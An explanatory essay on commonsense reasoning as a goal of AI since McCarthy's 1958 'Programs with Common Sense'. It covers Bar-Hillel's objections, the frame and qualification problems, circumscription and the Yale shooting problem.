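# Commonsense reasoning as a goal of artificial intelligence since 1958: what the term means and whether progress has stalled

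## What is commonsense reasoning?

In artificial intelligence (AI), commonsense reasoning means drawing the conclusions about everyday situations that people draw immediately, using knowledge that nearly everyone around them shares. Researchers have tried to give computers this ability since 1958, when the American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would have it. They have tried formal logic, very large hand-written collections of facts and, more recently, systems that learn from text. People still disagree about how much progress has been made and about what the ability is.

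People agree more easily on examples of commonsense reasoning than on a definition. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, both at New York University, includes these questions. If you stick a pin into a carrot and pull it out, is the hole in the carrot or in the pin? Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? If a six-foot person is holding a two-foot person, and you hear that they are father and son, do you need to ask which is which? If a party guest asks a robot waiter for a glass of wine, and the robot sees a dead cockroach at the bottom of the glass, should it pour? Davis and Marcus concede that such questions may seem silly, but argue that a machine that reads, sees or moves about a house runs into questions like these all the time.

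### Facts and inferences

Answering these questions requires facts and a way of using them. Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone in a community knows about everyday things, people and events but seldom states. For example, carrots are softer than pins, people do not eat polyester, and fathers are bigger than their small children. Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions about a particular situation from this knowledge.

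The cockroach example shows why the two need separate names. Probably nobody has ever learned, as a separate fact, that wine should not go into a glass with a cockroach in it. People know that cockroaches are dirty, that a guest who asks for wine means to drink it, that drinking after an insect disgusts most people, and that a waiter is there to please the guest. From these facts they infer that the waiter should fetch another glass. Davis and Marcus presume that an intelligent robot would likewise infer this when it needed to. Its programmers would then not have to foresee every insect in every kind of glass. But they would have to describe the knowledge that supports the inference and build a system powerful enough to carry it out, and both are hard.

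Researchers have long disagreed about whether knowledge or reasoning matters more to common sense. Doug Lenat, who spent decades directing Cyc, the largest attempt to write commonsense knowledge down by hand, described common sense to the magazine Communications of the ACM as "tens of millions of rules of thumb" that people almost never communicate explicitly. Even Lenat added that a system unable to reason logically does not have common sense. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021), two veterans of the field, nonetheless think that researchers have given nearly all their attention to the knowledge. They think researchers have neglected how people use the right piece of knowledge at the right moment, to decide what to do or to make sense of something unexpected. They point out that someone who tells a colleague to "use a little common sense here" is not asking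 for a fact, and that a person could do very well in a quiz of obvious facts, such as whether a wheelbarrow or a grizzly bear weighs more, and still act foolishly.

The computer scientist Yejin Choi doubts that there is a sharp line between knowledge and reasoning. *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022) discusses a sentence that began as a challenge from Marcus: "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches." Choi's team asked COMET, a program that had learned from a large collection of everyday facts and rules in plain English, why Gary did this. Quanta Magazine (2020) reported that not all of COMET's ten guesses made sense, but the first two did: Gary wanted to start a fire. Nothing in the collection covered stacking kindling, so this looks like reasoning. But it also depends on remembered knowledge of what people usually do with kindling, and an inference that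 someone makes often enough becomes remembered knowledge too. Choi therefore describes knowledge and reasoning as a continuum. That seems right for people and for programs that learn, but the distinction is still useful for diagnosis. A robot that pours the wine may have no information about cockroaches and disgust, or it may have that information and fail to apply it, and those faults need different repairs.

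### Why nobody writes it down

Common sense consists of things that are "utterly obvious to us", as Davis (1990) puts it in *Automating Common Sense*, the first chapter of a textbook on the subject. Davis worries that people therefore badly underestimate how much a computer needs to be told. Few people asked to list what they know about carrots, for example, would mention that a carrot cannot make a hole in a pin. The chapter opens with characters from C. S. Lewis who do say such things, observing that it gets dark at night and that water is "powerful wet stuff". They are funny because their listeners already know this.

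Davis illustrates commonsense reasoning with a passage from Beatrix Potter's *The Tale of Benjamin Bunny*. Peter eats nothing, says that he would like to go home, and soon afterwards drops half the onions. Five-year-olds follow this easily, but to do so they have to grasp that Peter was carrying the onions, that things fall when let go, that he still has the other half, that wanting to go home is a sign of unease, and that saying so is a way of letting Benjamin know. Davis finds that understanding these three short clauses involves reasoning about quantity, space, time, physics, goals, plans, needs and communication.

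The silence makes it harder for a computer to learn common sense by reading. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), questioned the assumption, common in such work, that people write about things roughly as often as they happen. They called the mismatch between the two frequencies reporting bias. Writers mention murder far more often than breathing, though everybody breathes and very few people commit murder. A program that simply counted mentions would therefore misjudge how often ordinary things happen.

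Choi notes that people may also be misled into expecting these conclusions to be easy for machines because people reach them without effort. Someone short of lettuce never even thinks of the polyester shirt, but a program that searches through possibilities needs a way to avoid considering the shirt and other irrelevant objects.

### Some terms from logic and computing

Formal logic is a notation for stating facts and rules so exactly that a machine can work out what follows from them by the form of the statements alone. Deduction is inference of the strictest kind: if the starting statements are true, the conclusion must be true. Davis illustrates both with an old riddle. A man who has no brothers or sisters says of another man, "that man's father is my father's son". Who is the other man? Before a program can answer, someone has to define the family words for it. The definition of a brother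 is

∀X,Y brother(X,Y) ⇔ [X ≠ Y ∧ male(X) ∧ ∃Z (parent(Z,X) ∧ parent(Z,Y))]

X is a brother of Y exactly when X and Y are different people, X is male, and some person Z is a parent of both. The proof has four steps.

1. Anyone who shares a parent with the speaker is the speaker's brother, the speaker's sister, or the speaker.
2. The speaker has no brothers or sisters, so "my father's son" can only be the speaker.
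3. The other man's father is therefore the speaker.
4. The other man is male, and a son is a male child, so he is the speaker's son.

It takes four definitions, three facts and the assumption that everyone is either male or female. Without the condition X ≠ Y, every man with a recorded parent would be his own brother, which no one explaining the word "brother" to a child would think to rule out.

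A knowledge base stores facts and rules in a form from which a program can draw inferences. Given the facts that Fleur is Soames's daughter and Winifred is his sister, along with the relevant definitions, the program can infer that Winifred is Fleur's aunt, even though nobody entered that fact. Missing facts cause more trouble than recorded ones. If the knowledge base lists no husband for Winifred, she may be single, or nobody may have entered her husband. Davis advises that the designer may choose either interpretation but must be clear about which, because every later inference depends on it.

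Deduction appeals to designers because a program that starts from truths and only deduces will never produce a falsehood. But most everyday inference is plausible reasoning, which reaches conclusions that are reasonable given what one knows but not guaranteed. If you find the mailbox empty, you conclude that your spouse is already home. If you see three or four white fire engines in a new town, you conclude that the town paints them white. If you see a car coming down the street, you conclude that it has a driver, though in cities with driverless taxis this is less safe than it was when Davis used the example in 1990. Choi's example is Roger Shepard's drawing of two monsters in a tunnel. Viewers see a hostile monster chasing a frightened one, though the two faces are identical. They could not have deduced the fear with certainty, and they drop the whole story when told that the monsters are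 practising a dance.

A language model is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and its makers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody enters the fact that pins are hard into it. Any knowledge it has of that fact lies in the numerical settings produced by training, where nobody can look it up as they could in a knowledge base. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an agreed way of scoring. Choi complained in 2022 that most benchmarks for reasoning require the system to pick an answer from a list. People looking at the monsters come up with "it's running away" without being given a list.

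### Good judgement, and the philosophers

In ordinary speech, "common sense" mostly means good judgement. A hiker who sets out in a thunderstorm lacks it, even though the hiker knows what lightning does. AI researchers have usually meant something less demanding, what Davis calls the knowledge "possessed by every schoolchild" and the methods for making obvious inferences from it. Brachman and Levesque stress acting sensibly, which is closer to the everyday meaning.

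Philosophers have used the phrase in other ways. For Aristotle, the common sense was the power to perceive features that more than one sense can detect, such as shape, movement and number, as the University of Vermont's *de Anima 3.1*, a set of teaching notes on the passage, explains. One can both see and feel that a ball is round, for example. Aristotle uses the expression only a handful of times, and scholars have never agreed on what else he meant by it, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Aristotle on the Common Sense*. Thomas Reid, in eighteenth-century Scotland, meant by common sense a set of self-evident principles that are "no sooner understood than they are believed", in words quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*. One of them is that the things we distinctly perceive really exist. G. E. Moore comes closest to the AI researchers.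 Moore's *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925) begins with a list of "such obvious truisms as not to be worth stating", which could be entered into a knowledge base: that he has a body, that it was smaller when it was born, and that the earth had existed for many years before that. But Moore wanted statements that he knew with certainty, to set against philosophers whose views conflicted with them. A robot's designer will also include "birds fly", which is false of penguins, because it helps the robot in everyday situations.

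### Why AI researchers thought machines needed it

The oldest argument that machines need common sense comes from language. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that machine translation would need knowledge of the world, and Terry Winograd supplied the best-known illustration in 1972. In the sentence "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" is the council. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" becomes the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so Davis and Marcus conclude that a reader must be relying on knowledge of how councils and demonstrators typically stand towards violence. The example is still a good illustration of what people do, but it has become a weaker argument about what machines must do. Leora Morgenstern, who helped to develop a test made of such sentences, told Communications of the ACM that its designers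 had expected a system to need commonsense reasoning to pass. They were wrong, Morgenstern said, because the statistics of a large enough body of text carry much of the information. Morgenstern still held that the systems which passed had no common sense.

Davis and Marcus illustrate commonsense reasoning in vision with a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen. Viewers infer that there is a table under the yellow tablecloth, that pegs or hooks hold up the scissors on the wall, and that the tap has a hot-water knob somewhere behind the dish rack, although they can't see any of these things. Several objects they can see, such as a chair with only its top showing, would be hard to identify if cut out of the picture.

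Robots provide the strongest case for commonsense reasoning, because a robot in a house will meet situations that its makers did not plan for. If a cat runs in front of a cleaning robot, the robot must not run it over, sweep it up or put it away on a shelf. A programmer can forbid all three once somebody has thought of them, but not the situations that nobody has thought of. Brachman and Levesque call the general fault brittleness, the tendency of a system that performs well within its specialty to fail absurdly just outside it. A chess program can be brittle and still work because it only has to play chess, but a self-driving car cannot. On their account, people get through much of the day by routine and use common sense when something odd interrupts it, which the machines of the time could not do.

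Researchers who accept all this still disagree about how much progress AI has made towards common sense. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Davis wrote in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that much of what they had raised in 2015 remained unsolved, though they were judging by systems that newer ones have since replaced. Whether progress has stalled depends partly on what “common sense” means, because someone who takes it to mean a stock of facts will measure progress differently from someone who takes it to mean sound inference or sensible behaviour. Researchers may not need to settle the definition, since biologists have got a long way without an agreed definition of life.

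## What did McCarthy propose in 1958, and what was objected?

*Programs with Common Sense* (1958), the paper that made common sense a goal of AI, included a definition of it. John McCarthy, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented the paper at a symposium on the "mechanisation of thought processes" at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London. *The First International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence*, on the History of Information website, dates the meeting to 24–27 November 1958. So does a progress report that McCarthy wrote for MIT soon afterwards with Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI project there with him. McCarthy later gave the date as December on his own web page, where he also described the paper as probably the first on logical AI, in which a computer holds its information about the world as statements in logic.

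In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy recalled an earlier plan to represent a brain and its surroundings as finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed number of states. He told the mathematician John von Neumann about it, and von Neumann urged him to write it up. McCarthy instead decided it was a bad idea, because the structure of such a machine gave him no way to represent knowledge. The ideas in the Teddington paper were the first that he continued to believe in.

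### What programs could already do

By 1958 a few programs did things that educated people find hard. The Logic Theory Machine, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved with play by adjusting the weight it gave to features of a position, and it avoided repeating moves that had led to a loss. Herbert Gelernter was working at IBM on a program to prove geometry theorems.

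The MIT group soon added to the list. According to a later progress report from McCarthy and Minsky's group, by about the start of 1961 James Slagle had a program that integrated about 70 kinds of formula, 38 of them from MIT's first-year calculus examinations. It took about 13 minutes on each of two harder examples. Students had a chess program that solved checkmate-in-three problems in an average of 1.1 minutes.

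McCarthy complained that no program could yet do the simple verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do. Even a machine that could pass part of a calculus examination could not work out how to get to the airport.

### The definition

By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it deduces, without being prompted, "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of anything it is told together with what it already knows.

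"Sufficiently wide" sets no threshold, and McCarthy did not say what the class had to be sufficient for. "Immediate" is a little clearer. The first version of the program would write down every conclusion it could reach in one step, such as "Rex barks" from "all dogs bark" and "Rex is a dog". But the number of steps depends on how the premises are written, and a person's common sense does not. McCarthy's paper offers two ways to state that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. One lets a program conclude in a single step that a desk in a house is in the county where the house stands. The other, which first describes "at" as a transitive relation and then states what transitive relations do, takes two steps.

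The definition also leaves out the part of the program that McCarthy considered most important. He wrote that the program's intelligence, "if any", would lie in the procedures that chose which premises to reason from, not in the routine that drew the conclusions. Read literally, the definition would allow a program to have common sense even if it drew thousands of correct but useless conclusions. Later in the paper, McCarthy did add one condition, that the program's stored facts must not be so specific to a problem that storing them amounts to solving it in advance.

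### A program that takes advice

McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker. He eventually wanted a program that learned from experience as well as people do, and he thought existing methods would not lead there. Samuel's checkers program, for example, could adjust its weights because Samuel had provided for that, but it could not have discovered an abstract principle of strategy that he had not thought of.

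One alternative was to let a machine try out arbitrary behaviours, represented as nerve nets, Turing machines (a mathematical model of a computer) or ordinary programs, and keep the good ones. McCarthy objected that interesting behaviours are extremely rare among possible ones, and that a small, sensible change in behaviour usually requires a complicated change in the net or program. He compared this approach to breeding animals from blueprints, where a random change would usually produce a wart or parts that did not meet.

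McCarthy listed five features that a system would need if it was to develop intelligence of the human kind:

1. It can represent any behaviour at all, for instance by writing programs in a general-purpose language.
2. It has a simple way to express interesting changes in behaviour.
3. It can improve everything about its behaviour except the most routine parts, including its means of improvement.
4. It has some notion of partial success, because on hard problems outright success is too rare to learn from.
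5. It can build procedures and use them as units in larger ones.

McCarthy's paper is mainly about making changes simple to express. He reasoned that a program able to learn something "must first be capable of being told it", so he planned to work on telling programs things before working on how they learn.

People mostly instruct one another with declarative sentences, which describe the situation, plus a few imperatives that convey what they want. Programmers in 1958 gave computers almost nothing but imperatives. McCarthy granted that imperatives run faster and don't require the machine to have previous knowledge. But a declarative sentence can combine with what the listener already knows, and it has consequences that the speaker doesn't have to state. Its meaning also depends less on the order in which things are said, so the speaker can add an afterthought. The speaker also needs to know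 little about the listener's state of mind or how the program works. For example, if someone told the Advice Taker that there was a bank in the county, it should be able to plan a drive to the bank without being reprogrammed.

The case for making programs that can be told things before making programs that can learn looks weaker now than in 1958. Language models, built on descendants of the nerve net, learned much of what they know before people could usefully tell them things in sentences. McCarthy's account of why telling is valuable has held up better, since people instruct these models in much the way he wanted to instruct the Advice Taker.

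### Getting to the airport

McCarthy illustrated the proposal with a small problem. I am at my desk at home, my car is at home too, and I want to go to the airport. The answer is to walk to the car and drive. The Advice Taker was to reach it from facts like these:

| Premise | Meaning |
|---|---|
| at(I, desk) | I am at the desk. |
| at(desk, home), at(car, home) | The desk and the car are at home. |
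| at(home, county), at(airport, county) | Home and the airport are in the county. |
| walkable(home), drivable(county) | It is possible to walk around the home and drive around the county. |
| want(at(I, airport)) | I want to be at the airport. |

It also needed rules. The rule for walking, with ∧ for "and", is

at(I,y) ∧ at(y,x) ∧ at(z,x) ∧ walkable(x) → can(go(y,z,walking))

If I am at y, y and z are both in the area x, and x is walkable, then I can walk from y to z. The rule for driving is similar, but the area must be drivable, the car must be at y, and I must be at the car. A third rule describes the result of going anywhere:

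did(go(x,y,z)) → at(I,y)

Once I have gone from x to y by any means z, I am at y.

The remaining rules are about plans in general. McCarthy wrote canachult(x,y,z), apparently short for "can achieve ultimately", to mean that when x is true, I can do y, and doing so will eventually make z true. One rule establishes this for a single action, and another joins two actions into a sequence. Under the last rule, if x is true now, a two-part plan leads from x to w, and I want w, then the program is to do the first part.

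The argument then has eight steps.

1. By the walking rule, with home as the area, if I am at the desk I can walk to the car.
2. By the driving rule, with the county as the area, if I am at the car I can drive from home to the airport.
3. If I have walked from the desk to the car, I am at the car.
4. If I have driven from home to the airport, I am at the airport.
5. From steps 1 and 3, walking takes me from being at the desk to being at the car.
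6. From steps 2 and 4, driving takes me from being at the car to being at the airport.
7. Joining these, walking and then driving takes me from the desk to the airport.
8. I am at the desk and I want to be at the airport, so do(go(desk,car,walking)).

The eighth conclusion is a command, which the program obeys. It gets up from the desk and walks to the car.

Even at this size the premises have a gap. The rule about going changes where I am and does not mention the car. When I arrive at the airport, the program's facts still place the car at home, although I have just driven it away. Keeping track of what an action changes, and of what it leaves alone, soon became a research problem of its own, the frame problem. (The question about walking or driving to a car wash, which caught out chatbots in 2026, also depends on where the car ends up.)

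### Finding the premises

McCarthy assumed that a machine able to find its way around as well as a person would already have nearly all these premises in memory, along with a great many others. Running its deduction routine on all of them would take too long, so the machine needed a way to pick out the sixteen or so that mattered.

McCarthy's tentative answer was to give a property list to each thing about which the program had something to record. For most Americans, he suggested, the number 1776 would have such a list because they associate it with the Revolution, while 3812 would not. To find its premises, the program would first look for anything listed under wanting to be at the airport. If it found nothing, it would look under wanting to be somewhere, where it would find the rules about walking and driving and a reminder to check where it was. Then it would look under wanting anything,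 where it would find the rules about plans. Further searches would move from the desk and the airport to the places that contain them. McCarthy admitted that this answer was incomplete and promised to make the search rules exact in another paper before any programming started.

### Bar-Hillel's objections

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the philosopher and critic of machine translation, opened the discussion by suggesting that McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In the printed record, *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel raises several objections, some of which have held up better than others.

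Bar-Hillel first objected to treating "at" as transitive. If I am at my desk and my desk is at home, "at" seems to mean something like "part of, or right next to". But being next to something is not transitive. If it were, a chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he was using "at" as a convenient label for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it, not trying to capture the English word. That is a reasonable reply, though a person at a desk is not a place inside the desk. In any case, the objection does not undermine the plan, because none of the argument's eight steps uses transitivity, even though McCarthy introduced it as something the argument would need.

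Bar-Hillel also did not see the point of assuming that the premises were already in memory. If McCarthy meant only that a machine must know what a person knows in order to behave like one, Bar-Hillel thought this was hardly worth mentioning. McCarthy replied that he could have given the program a separate sentence for each pair of places a person can drive between, but n places in the county would require n(n−1)/2 sentences, or 4,950 for a hundred places. Nobody memorizes such a list, so supplying it would be cheating. The program can reach the same conclusions from one rule about driving and one fact about the county. I think McCarthy had the stronger argument, because his answer explains why a program with common sense needs to reason as well as remember.

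Bar-Hillel's objection about relevance was much stronger. He asked how a machine with "countless millions of facts" in memory would pick out the few it needed. He did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. He put the difficulty at 10<sup>10</sup> orders of magnitude beyond guiding proofs in simple logic, the task Newell and Simon had taken on. This standard is too high, because people do not sort all the facts in the universe either, and a program only has to find enough facts to act on. But the question was a good one, and McCarthy did not address it in his printed reply. Brachman and Levesque were still raising it more than sixty years later.

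Bar-Hillel also objected that the conclusion, "Walk from your desk to your car", does not follow from the premises in any serious sense. It might be cheaper to take a taxi, or the traveler could cancel the flight. The premises also leave out time, although the right action depends on when the traveler has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast the car goes.

McCarthy replied that the logic was supposed to be faultless, but that nobody could guarantee the premises. He meant the program to deduce that it should walk to the car, not that it would reach the airport. This answers the charge of bad logic, since the command does follow from his rules, but not the charge that the rules are bad. Under the last rule, the program must take the first step of any plan that would work. If someone added the facts about taxis, the program would deduce that it should both phone for a taxi and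 walk to the car, and it would have no means of choosing. It would also set off for a flight that had left an hour earlier.

McCarthy later accepted much of this criticism as a list of things to do. His 1983 note *The travel problem in FOL and Prolog* returns to planning a trip and sets out what a proper treatment should cover. Because situations change, whether a fact is true has to depend on the time or situation. Travellers have to get information along the way and overcome obstacles. They also plan in different amounts of detail, and an experienced traveller puts off every decision that can wait. The note also relies on defaults, which are assumptions that hold unless something shows otherwise. Ordinary deduction cannot handle defaults, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so researchers developed nonmonotonic reasoning.

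### Would it scale?

The underlying disagreement was about the size of the example. Bar-Hillel thought that making the airport argument sound would increase its complexity "by many orders of magnitude", and doubted that McCarthy had taken even the first step towards that. McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model. But he thought that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that researchers could easily enlarge the model once they had solved them.

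McCarthy was right that the difficulties appear early, since sixteen premises were enough to leave the car in the wrong place. The second half of his claim has done badly. Programs that could solve his small problems arrived within a decade or so but did not lead easily to large ones, and Bar-Hillel predicted the amount of work more accurately. In the 2007 interview for the Computer History Museum, McCarthy described the problem of representing commonsense knowledge, in logic or in any other way, as "still unsolved, or at least incompletely solved". He still thought that logic, with some extensions, was fundamental, and that the mistake had been to expect quick success.

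Bar-Hillel had warned against letting a machine regularly reason from false premises. Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition by computer, replied that in his experience nobody had ever reasoned from any other kind. He criticized McCarthy instead for taking deductive logic for granted, since he thought a mind has to construct it. Selfridge cared whether McCarthy could get the program to work by making small changes to it, which nobody yet knew. When Bar-Hillel objected that this was no defence of a program meant to reason faultlessly, Selfridge answered, "I am not defending his programme, I am only defending him."

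Selfridge's point is stronger now, because language models learn to draw everyday conclusions without being given rules of deduction. McCarthy responded to critics of this sort in the 2007 interview. He said that people often do not reach their conclusions by logic, but they can recognise a correct logical argument and can be shown a flaw in their own. That is a good reason to want logic for checking conclusions, but a weaker reason to expect that a machine must use logic to find them.

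### Was the Advice Taker ever built?

Nobody built the Advice Taker as McCarthy described it, though he and Minsky intended to for several years. According to their MIT progress reports, most of the group's effort went into better ways to communicate with a computer, meaning the Advice Taker and Lisp, the programming language they would write it in. McCarthy explained in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I* (1960) that the group had designed Lisp to make experiments with the Advice Taker easier. Lisp stores a formula as a list with its main operation first, so x + 3y + z becomes (PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z), and a reasoning program can identify the kind of expression from the first item. Lisp also adopted the idea of property lists.

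Lisp flourished, but the Advice Taker did not appear. In *History of Lisp*, McCarthy (1979) lists the main early applications he could remember: calculations about electrical networks, Slagle's calculus program and a program for checking proofs. The Advice Taker is not among them. Small computers may have been part of the reason. In the MIT group's 1961 account, Slagle reported that much of the previous year's work had gone into fitting the calculus program into 32,768 words of memory, and concluded that anything more complex would need substantially more.

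Researchers did build parts of the idea. In the same account, Minsky described studying "a version of the Advice Taker" that was restricted to writing programs for algebra. He wanted to know what to do when a program has two goals and the best plan for one spoils the plan for the other, which McCarthy's last rule doesn't account for. Fischer Black, later known for the Black–Scholes option-pricing formula, also built a system. According to an extract on hopl.info, an online history of programming languages, it could do all of McCarthy's Advice Taker problems, and its deductive power was equal to propositional calculus. That logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", is weaker than the one McCarthy had in mind. Cordell Green made another attempt in 1969, using a notation of McCarthy's in which facts hold in particular situations.

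These programs show that a machine could carry out the airport deduction if someone supplied suitable premises. McCarthy had wanted a program that could find the premises itself among its stored facts, and that anyone could improve just by telling it something.

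## Why did logic need more than deduction?

A program that can only deduce is hard to correct by telling it something new, because it never gives up an old conclusion. People give up conclusions all the time. In an example of McCarthy's, you hire someone to build a cage for your bird, and the builder plans to put a top on it. Then you mention that the bird is a penguin, and the builder leaves the top off. The original plan was reasonable, because you hadn't said what kind of bird it was and the builder assumed the usual case, a bird that can fly.

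AI researchers found they needed this kind of reasoning when they tried to describe what an action changes and what it leaves the same.

### The frame problem

In the airport example of 1958, the program's facts still placed the car at home after the traveller had driven it away. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, a British computer scientist, published a notation that avoids this, the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so a program works with a few facts about each. Every fact that can change carries the name of the situation in which it holds, and result(a,s) stands for the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s. A rule for driving might then be

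at(I,car,s) ∧ at(car,home,s) → at(car,airport,result(drive(home,airport),s))

If I am at the car and the car is at home, then after I drive to the airport, the car is at the airport. This no longer conflicts with the car being at home earlier, because the two facts belong to different situations.

The program has been told that the desk was at home before the drive, but it can't deduce where the desk is afterwards unless someone adds a rule that driving does not move desks. McCarthy and Hayes met this difficulty when they tried to prove that a person who looks up someone's number and dials it will get into conversation with them. The proof failed because they could not show that the caller still had a telephone after opening the phone book. Hanks and McDermott (1986) give a similar example in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. John wakes up and eats breakfast,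 but the axioms don't imply that he is still awake.

McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. With m actions and n facts that can change, an author may have to write about m × n statements of what does not change. Suppose a household robot has 100 actions and tracks 1,000 facts, and each action changes five of them. Of the 100,000 pairs of an action and a fact, 500 involve a change, and the other 99,500 each need a statement that the action leaves the fact unchanged.

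### The qualification problem

A rule about what an action does change also causes trouble, because the action can fail for reasons the rule leaves out. The car may have a flat battery, or the road may be closed. McCarthy's *Circumscription*, published in 1980, calls this the qualification problem and illustrates it with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. A programmer can add all this to the rule, and someone will still think of another requirement. Each addition also makes the rule harder to apply, because the program has to establish every condition before it can use the boat.

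McCarthy makes the same point with a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. When you object that the puzzle includes no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't exclude one. If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. When you give up and tell him the answer, he complains that the boat might leak. He is logically right every time, but ordinary solvers assume without being told that the puzzle includes everything that matters.

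Adding axioms cannot give a deductive program this habit. If a conclusion follows from a set of facts, it also follows from any larger set that includes them, because the same proof still works. Logicians call this property monotonicity. A program that had deduced "there is no other way across" would have to keep that conclusion even after someone told it about a bridge. McCarthy therefore wanted a kind of inference that lacks this property. Researchers call it nonmonotonic reasoning.

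### Circumscription

McCarthy's own proposal was a rule called circumscription. It lets a program conjecture that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts. If A(P) stands for the facts about a property P, circumscribing P allows the program to use

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

Here Φ can be any property. If Φ would satisfy all the facts about P, and everything with Φ also has P, then only things with Φ have P. For example, suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, and let Φ be the property of being A, B or C. Φ satisfies the facts, and everything with Φ is a block, so A, B and C are the only blocks. If someone adds that D is a block, Φ no longer satisfies the facts, and the conclusion no longer follows.

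The same idea can be put in terms of models, which are complete ways the world could be, given the facts. A model is minimal if there is no other model in which only some of the same things have the property. The program concludes whatever is true in every minimal model. If the only fact is that A or B is a block, A is the only block in one minimal model and B is the only block in another. The program can conclude that there is exactly one block, but not which it is.

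For rules with exceptions, McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984) minimises abnormality. "Birds fly" becomes

bird(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x) → flies(x)

If x is a bird and is not abnormal, x flies. The standard example goes like this.

1. The program knows this rule, and that Tweety and Polly are birds.
2. It can't yet deduce that either of them flies, because either might be abnormal.
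3. Nothing in the facts forces anything to be abnormal, so in the minimal models nothing is.
4. Tweety and Polly are therefore normal birds, and by the rule they fly.
5. Someone now tells the program that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are birds that do not fly.
6. If Tweety were normal, the rule would make it fly. So Tweety is abnormal in every model, and in the minimal models nothing else is.
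7. The program withdraws its conclusion about Tweety and now believes that Tweety does not fly. It still believes that Polly does.

The first rule did not need to list penguins, ostriches and birds with broken wings as exceptions, and a programmer could add each one later, as McCarthy had wanted for the Advice Taker. But McCarthy had to attach abnormality to particular aspects of a thing, because a penguin is abnormal in how it gets about and normal in having feathers. He also had to decide what may differ between the models that the program compares. In his 1980 version, they had to agree about everything except the property being minimised. They would have had to agree about who flies, so a model in which Tweety was abnormal and stayed on the ground would have counted as minimal too. If the models may also differ about which birds are penguins, a program whose only information about penguins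 is that they do not fly will conclude that there are none, because that reduces abnormality.

Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues write in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) that, after decades of research, arguably nobody knows how to fully represent "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly", or how to reason with them.

### The Yale shooting problem

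Circumscription seemed to offer a way out of the frame problem. One rule could replace the robot's 99,500 statements:

holds(f,s) ∧ ¬abnormal(f,a,s) → holds(f,result(a,s))

A fact that holds in a situation still holds after an action, unless that combination of fact, action and situation is abnormal. The program assumes as few abnormalities as it can. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, tested this on a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person who was alive at the start. Loading makes the gun loaded, and a shot from a loaded gun kills, which counts as an abnormality because the person does not stay alive. No axiom gives waiting any effect.

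Everyone who hears this story expects the person to die. Hanks and McDermott found that the axioms have two minimal models:

| Time | Expected story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The only abnormality | The person stops being alive at the shot | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

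In the unwanted story, the gun becomes unloaded for no apparent reason while nothing is happening. That is abnormal, but it makes the shot harmless, so nothing abnormal happens to the person. Each story has one abnormality, and none can have fewer, because if everything persisted until the shot, the gun would be loaded and the person would die, which is also abnormal. Both stories are therefore minimal models, and the program can conclude only that the person ends up either alive or dead.

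Ties of this kind are not always a fault. In another standard example, one rule is that Quakers are pacifists, another is that Republicans are not, and the question is whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. Giving no answer seems right there. In the shooting story, people have no doubt about the answer, but the program still can't give it. Other logics had the same problem as circumscription. Hanks and McDermott got the same two stories from the default logic of the Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter, and from a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent.

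Hanks and McDermott traced the problem to the order of reasoning. You get the expected story if you start at the beginning and assume that everything is normal for as long as you can, and the other if you start at the end and work backwards. Yoav Shoham had already proposed a logic that selects the story in which abnormalities come as late as possible, and Vladimir Lifschitz had proposed a form of circumscription that can do the same. Hanks and McDermott agreed that these gave the right answer, but objected that circumscription was supposed to be a simple, general rule that yielded sensible conclusions in any subject. Now someone had to know the sensible conclusions first and then pick a version of the rule that produced them.

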